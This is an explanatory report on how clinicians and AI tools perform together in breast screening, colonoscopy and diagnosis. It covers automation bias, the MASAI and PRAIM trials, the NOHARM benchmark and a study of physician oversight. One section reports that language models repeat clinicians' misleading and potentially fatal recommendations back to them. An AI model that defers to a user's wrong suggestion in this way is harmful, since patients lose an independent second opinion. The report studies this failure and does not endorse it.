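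The oldest tool of this kind is computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a doctor to check. It spread through American clinics offering mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, before anyone had done large-scale studies of its effects. Joshua Fenton and colleagues in 2007 and Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found no gain in accuracy. Imaging Technology News (2023) mentions several studies in which the software could even impair radiologists' performance. Today's programs are much more accurate, but any impairment from the older ones suggests that the marks changed how radiologists read, since radiologists who ignored the marks would have performed no worse.

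### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what radiologists do when the software is wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

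| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then misread more than half of the mammograms.

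These figures probably overstate the problem in practice, because no patient's care depended on the answers and a 30% error rate is far higher than that of the systems in clinical use. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that the study did not compare these results with those of readers working without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard enough that readers would have misread them anyway.

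Whether such a tool helps depends on how often it is wrong. If R, W and U are a radiologist's accuracy with good suggestions, bad suggestions and no suggestions, the tool lowers overall accuracy once the share of bad suggestions exceeds (R − U) ÷ (R − W). The experiment did not measure U, but if it were 75% for everyone, a very experienced radiologist would do worse with the tool when more than about 20% of its suggestions were wrong, and an inexperienced one when more than about 8% were. A tool with an error rate between those two figures could therefore help the very experienced radiologist and harm the inexperienced one.

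Following a wrong suggestion is an error of commission. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined this error in brain scans and, unlike the study by Dratsch and colleagues, included readings without AI. Nine readers each assessed 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI marks and once without. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a harmless feature. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without the AI mark. Experience may have protected them better than it protected the radiologists in the mammography experiment because a mark points to a particular vessel, which an expert can inspect. A BI-RADS rating applies to the whole examination, so checking it means rereading the mammogram.

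An error of omission occurs when someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the AI. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that radiologists treat unmarked areas as already checked.

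People can mislead doctors in the same way. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A second radiologist who already knew the first one's opinion might therefore add little. Screening programmes that use two radiologists can avoid this by having them read the images independently.

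### Two ways of using AI in breast screening

In standard double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, the case is usually discussed before they decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. This takes a lot of time in a specialty with too few doctors, and nearly all of the mammograms show no cancer. Two large European studies tested different ways of using AI to help.

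The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, adds that the software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and could overrule the software.

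The German PRAIM study kept two radiologists for every mammogram. It followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The study did not randomise the women. For each examination, each of the 119 radiologists involved chose whether to use a viewer with AI, and the examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used it. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

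The viewer had two AI features. The first tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal before anyone read them. The second, a "safety net", covered the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to look again and accept or reject the suggestion. The viewer displayed no AI result for the remaining examinations.

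| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – | Not directly compared | – |

MASAI's recall figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, and PRAIM's rates are adjusted for differences between the groups. A 44% reduction in workload is close to the 50% expected if each mammogram had only one reader.

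### Cancers that appear between screenings

The MASAI trial's main test was the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. This matters for safety because a single reader using AI might find more cancers at screening but also miss more of the dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women over two years in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported reading did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, and much weaker evidence that it reduced them.

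The counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* make the benefit harder to interpret. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65. Others may be cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. The rest may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm but expose women to unnecessary treatment.

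Overdiagnosis can also raise sensitivity, which in the trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it rises even if the extra cancers they find are harmless. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but had the same 93 interval cancers as the group without AI, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

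*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the extra detection as a genuine benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can also be overdiagnosed. None of MASAI's published analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

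The concern is greater in PRAIM, where about 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct and may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the extra detection leads to fewer interval cancers.

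### What PRAIM's radiologists did with the AI

PRAIM's results also depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. The recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, so the small reduction in recalls appeared only after adjustment. The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer to get through the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts together for part of the study, and because it didn't share annotations well with other viewers when colleagues met to discuss a case. The researchers adjusted for the AI's initial assessment and for which radiologists read the examination, and several other methods of analysis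 gave similar results, but this is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

The safety net is easier to assess because the study recorded each step. Radiologists using the viewer saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the study. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody knows yet how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

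The normal tag carries a risk of errors of omission. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with no AI result. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms, since radiologists may be less inclined to recall a woman whose mammogram is tagged normal. The same reluctance could make them miss a cancer. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal (0.13 per 1,000), compared with 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000).

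This difference is weak evidence of a problem, because the numbers are small and radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI. They also recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag in the AI group, which would be odd if they had stopped paying attention. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the loss would be about one cancer per 10,000 tagged examinations, far less than the estimated gain from using the AI.

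Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, with the software deciding alone for more than half of the women. The calculation cannot include cancers in the tagged examinations that both the software and the radiologists missed.

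Both MASAI and PRAIM depend on the software's thresholds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of an AI model on past mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the older version would have sent about one in eight of these cancers to a single radiologist. Neither version gave a 10 to more than about 45% of the mammograms from women who later had interval cancers.

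Thresholds can also stop working as intended when the software moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 past examinations from the NHS. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset its threshold. If a programme had been using such a score to assign readers, the shift could have sent too many or too few mammograms to a second radiologist.

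### Colonoscopy and the question of deskilling

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI tools analyse the live video and mark possible growths on the screen.

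*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Results in ordinary practice are less consistent. In a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI, because the evidence about its effect on bowel cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

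*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who are used to AI perform without it. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then had it on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre while the doctors were learning to use AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

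Budzyń and colleagues infer that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. The adenoma detection rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The later patients included a higher proportion of men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the bowel wall when AI was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

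But the patients may also have changed in ways the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. Zhou points out that the researchers did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

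In the second period, the adenoma detection rate with AI was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% that the same group of doctors had achieved before they had any AI. One possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered that period's rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the doctors' unaided performance declined and AI made up for part of the loss. They add that such a decline could have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials if doctors in the control groups were already used to it. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

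Even if the drop is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have stopped searching as carefully, which would be easier to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer. In a reply to critics, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

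Later studies have not reproduced the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the final rate was no different from the first after adjustment for the patients. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but it did not clearly improve or worsen their performance afterwards.

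The Norwegian study is large enough to make it unlikely that its experienced doctors had a lasting drop as big as the Polish one, but the two studies tested slightly different things. In Poland, the doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI before the researchers measured them again, so a loss of vigilance may have had time to wear off, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool they hardly use. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

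Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Okumura study, calls the result a reassuring signal. But the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, though they studied only six.

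### Why the same pairing helps in one design and harms in another

The benefit in MASAI and the harm in the eye-tracking experiment can both be real. Suppose the software marks the cancer in 90 of 100 women with breast cancer and misses it in the other 10. At the rates in the experiment, a radiologist working alone would find about 7 of those 10 cancers, and a radiologist using the software would find about 4. The software still helps overall if its marks lead the radiologist to find more than three extra cancers among the other 90. An experiment made up largely of cases the software got wrong measures the loss but gives little idea of how often it occurs.

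Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can check easily, and least when it gives a conclusion that takes as much work to check as to reach. This fits the contrast between the brain scans and the BI-RADS ratings, though nobody has tested it directly. But clinicians don't always look at what the AI marks. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI result. Some said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence had changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

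A programme can limit errors of both kinds by withholding the AI's opinion until the radiologist has formed one. PRAIM's safety net does this for the most suspicious mammograms, but radiologists see its normal tag before they form an opinion. A stricter version uses AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. Any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, also added AI after two human readers and estimated that it could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Because the first two radiologists don't see the AI result, a missing mark can't make them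 less attentive, but the AI also saves them no time.

The MASAI trial saved radiologists time and still found more cancers, so hiding the AI result from them isn't essential. A second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest AI scores, where a second opinion was most likely to matter. The weak point is a cancer with a low score, because only one radiologist reads that mammogram, and they do so having seen a reassuring score.

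Colonoscopy has fewer protections than breast screening. The AI's marks appear while the doctor is still searching, so there is no independent first opinion to compare them with, and there is usually no second doctor. A mammogram, by contrast, stays on file and can be re-examined. Neither the doctor nor the software can detect an adenoma behind a fold of the bowel unless good technique brings it into the camera's view.

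Hospitals can check whether doctors lose that technique. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors can reasonably hand part of a task to a reliable tool, provided they can still manage when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The Polish centres could make that comparison only because their AI was off on some days. A hospital that always leaves it on would have no unaided results.

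## Physicians and language models: AI alone, doctor alone, or both

Breast screening software marks an image, and the radiologist decides what the marks mean. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, can read a whole case and propose the diagnosis, tests and treatment. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use such models. In several recent tests, the models scored higher than physicians. If doctors check a system that is right more often than they are, they may add more errors than they correct.

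### When a reviewer helps

Suppose an AI system gets a share e of its cases wrong. A physician reviews every case, fixes a share c of the errors and wrongly overrides a share h of the correct answers. The AI errors that survive review are e(1 − c), and the errors that the physician adds are (1 − e)h, so

team error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h.

Take a physician who fixes half of the errors (c = 50%) and spoils one correct answer in 20 (h = 5%). Over 1,000 cases, the result depends heavily on how good the AI was to begin with:

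| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the physician fixes | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers the physician spoils | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| Errors after review | 95 (9.5%) | 59 (5.9%) |

The physician is equally skilled in both columns. But the better system makes fewer errors for the physician to fix and gives more correct answers that the physician could spoil, so review almost triples its error rate. Review helps only when ec > (1 − e)h, or equivalently, when e > h ÷ (h + c). For this physician, review breaks even at an AI error rate of 9.1%. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a physician who fixes half of its errors can improve the results only by spoiling no more than about one in 100 correct answers.

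The formula treats every answer as right or wrong and every error as equally bad, but some errors do more harm than others. In the 2% column, the physician fixes 10 errors and adds 49. Review would still reduce total harm if the errors fixed were, on average, more than 4.9 times as harmful as the errors added. A physician who stops a few fatal prescriptions and orders some unnecessary blood tests could easily meet that condition.

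It also assumes that c and h stay the same as the AI improves, which is doubtful. Reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, as the mammography experiments suggest, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to recognise. Both effects would lower c. Growing trust would also lower h, since people override a system less when they trust it. A physician who approves everything has c and h of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged.

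Finally, the formula assumes that the physician reviews every case. Suppose instead that the system with a 2% error rate could flag 50 doubtful cases in 1,000, and that these contained 12 of its 20 errors. If the same physician reviewed only those 50, they would fix six errors and spoil about two correct answers, leaving 16 errors instead of 59. This benefit of deferral depends on the system identifying doubtful cases, and Wu and colleagues state that current language models cannot reliably signal uncertainty or the limits of their knowledge.

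### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that reaches a diagnosis by asking a series of questions. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had described the method in an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that a physician or an AI could work through in steps.

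Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a woman of 29 admitted to hospital with a sore throat, swelling around the tonsils and bleeding. The player can ask about her history or examination findings, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model then scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores four or more, which means that it would lead to largely the same treatment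 as the true diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest diseases, one picks the tests that would best separate them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the others' work. When the 2025 version ran on OpenAI's o3 model, the panel raised accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.9% but cut the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to $2,397. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

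EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results from *Science*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 complex cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 2025 version had tested only 21 physicians and had denied them textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, all of which doctors use every day. The arm with references partly addresses this objection. Access to textbooks and the internet narrowed the gap between physicians and MAI-DxO by 14 percentage points, to 47. The physicians still worked alone, whereas in practice a general physician faced with one of these cases would probably call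 a specialist. The lack of colleagues is a weaker objection for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points.

The simulation also makes diagnosis easier in ways that may favour a machine. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticises older tests for handing over all the facts at once. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But the gatekeeper is still far more helpful than a patient. It answers accurately, in clinical language, and has the results of an examination somebody else has already done. A real patient may misunderstand the question, forget a drug or be too confused to answer. Because the journal's cases all end in a diagnosis worth publishing, they can't be used to measure how often the system would find a disease in somebody who has none.

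*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) points out that much clinical information is neither text nor image, such as the sound of the lungs through a stethoscope, the feel of an enlarged liver, or the smell of ketones on the breath of a patient with diabetes. Whether models can combine such signals during a diagnosis is largely untested. In MAI-DxO's test, a human had already made any such observations and written them down.

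Another study, also in *Science*, found a smaller gap when researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model and physicians the records of 76 real emergency department patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians, a difference of about nine patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, while doctors in practice also attend to images, sounds and how the patient behaves. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved in the study, calls the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", but still sees an open question in how to introduce it in a way that improves care.

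Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested models up to GPT-5 and Grok 4 on cases that unfolded in stages. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete, but struggled to list possible diagnoses at the start, when they had little information. MAI-DxO also starts with very little information, and its 83% score shows that a system can still reach the right diagnosis if it can keep asking for more. But the score doesn't measure the quality of its first guesses, and in an emergency department a doctor may have to treat the patient based on those.

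None of these comparisons gives a value for c or h, because the physicians and the AI solved the cases separately. A physician who diagnoses 36% of cases correctly alone might be a terrible reviewer of MAI-DxO's diagnoses or a fairly good one, since it can be easier to recognise that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit than to think of the right one.

### Treatment advice and what it leaves out

The NOHARM benchmark (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) goes beyond diagnosis to test what a model would have the physician do next and how much harm could follow. Wu and colleagues built it from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249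 across all cases, and three physicians independently rated each action from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out).

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a cautious second attempt as reasonable, with a slower infusion and drugs beforehand to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, but both are fluent and organised, and a busy generalist could plausibly accept either.

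Researchers tested 20 notable language models and four clinical AI tools, which search medical literature or guidelines before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Omissions are hard to catch in review because, as with a silent sepsis alarm or an unmarked mammogram, nothing prompts the physician to object. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

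These rates probably overstate the danger of using the models sensibly. The strict grading program often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a primary care doctor might arrange without being told. The cases were picked for their clinical significance, and the figures describe what could happen in them if a doctor treated the advice as complete.

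The systems were also sensitive to details that should not have mattered. Specialists approved ten variations of each case that did not change the right course of action, such as adding an item to the medical history. All the models did worse on these variations. Irrelevant details can therefore cause a model to make mistakes even when it has all the relevant ones, which is a risk of supplying missing context by giving it the whole medical record.

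### Doctors who ignore good advice and doctors who accept bad advice

The 2026 revision of Wu and colleagues' paper adds a randomised study of 101 American physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order varied between physicians. The same grading program scored the plans, counting a severe error as heavily as 24 mild ones.

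Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, whether it was GPT-5.4 or a tool of their own choosing. The gain was modest, and they still scored below the leading models working alone. Some physicians hardly used the AI. Those who used the chat window averaged 1.8 messages per case, and in the transcripts GPT-5.4 often suggested something appropriate that the physician then left out.

Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if each physician had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plan. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers to their questions. So the physicians knew things that the AI had not told them, and they could also have learned from its suggestions. They achieved only part of the potential gain from working together.

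Part of the gap may not reflect worse care. The physicians were told to be thorough, but someone typing a plan for a study may still leave out advice they would routinely give a patient, and the scoring penalizes that. Physicians who chose to use the AI did better than those who didn't, but they may have been better or more diligent doctors anyway. The study also tested something slightly different from having physicians review the AI's plan. They started with an empty page and could consult the AI, so a good suggestion entered the plan only if they added it. If they had edited GPT-5.4's plan instead, its good suggestions would have stayed unless they deleted them. Their scores might well have been higher, but so might the number of bad suggestions that slipped through.

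Physicians can also make the opposite mistake of accepting bad suggestions, and training does not reliably prevent it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan among physicians who had all taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. One group could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice on a set of written cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in some of the cases. The physicians given the flawed advice made less accurate diagnoses, although they were free to ignore it and could consult other references. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial measured the effect of the errors but could not show whether physicians would have done better without AI. The result is consistent with the larger trial of 457 clinicians that Fournel and colleagues describe, in which a biased model reduced accuracy to well below the unaided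 level.

In terms of the formula, the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study had a high h because they ignored correct advice, and those in Qazi and colleagues' study had a low c because they missed errors. These problems are hard to fix together, because encouraging doctors to trust the AI more would lower h but also lower c, unless they also got better at telling good advice from bad.

### How the doctor changes the model's answer

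The AI's error rate, which this report has so far treated as fixed, can change in a conversation because the model also reacts to the doctor. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, in 21 versions with different settings, on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to still do its own analysis.

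When the clinician's list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the share of model answers that contained the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and every version improved. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gain is copying, because the answer was on the list. When the list came from a simulated clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's share fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first and by between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

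The misleading lists also included next steps that could harm the patient, which physicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps back to the clinician who had suggested them, GPT-5 at its highest setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

This undermines the AI as a second opinion when the doctor most needs one. If a doctor suspects a chest infection in a patient who actually has a clot in the lung, and mentions the suspected infection when asking for the model's view, the model becomes more likely to leave out the clot. The doctor then sees two opinions in agreement and grows more confident, although the second was partly based on the first. A doctor can keep the two opinions independent, as in the double reading of mammograms, by asking for the model's analysis before sharing their own.

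Lopez and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was telling the model that the clinician was uncertain. In the three models they tried, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. The second was running the same case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. But the filter would also remove good suggestions that appear in fewer than half of the runs, so it might add to omissions, which are already the main type of error in NOHARM.

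### Putting the doctor after the AI, or the AI after the doctor

Google's system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) takes a patient's history through a text conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice without a physician's approval. It asks questions until it can list possible diagnoses, then asks more to narrow the list. A second AI agent checks each message and removes anything that amounts to a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. When the conversation ends, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads the transcript, the note and the draft, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

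The trial used 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients, and the system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model much weaker than today's. One comparison group consisted of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. Both groups took histories under the same restrictions as the AI, and experienced physicians then reviewed everyone's work in the same way. Independent physicians rated the AI's history-taking, summaries, diagnoses and plans above those of both human groups, and the final decisions after review were also better when the AI had done the intake. The review took supervising physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

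Every group had a supervising physician, so the main comparison shows who should do the intake but not how much the supervisor adds. The restrictions also suited the AI, because clinicians do not normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of intake.

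Reviewing later lets one physician supervise many conversations without being present at any of them, but the physician has to judge the patient from a transcript. If the AI never asked about a recent flight or a family history of clots, the physician has to notice that the question is missing. Vedadi and colleagues reproduce one case in which the AI's note did not mention that the patient might need to be hospitalized. The physician in this design can at least arrange to speak to the patient, unlike a reviewer who can only click "approve".

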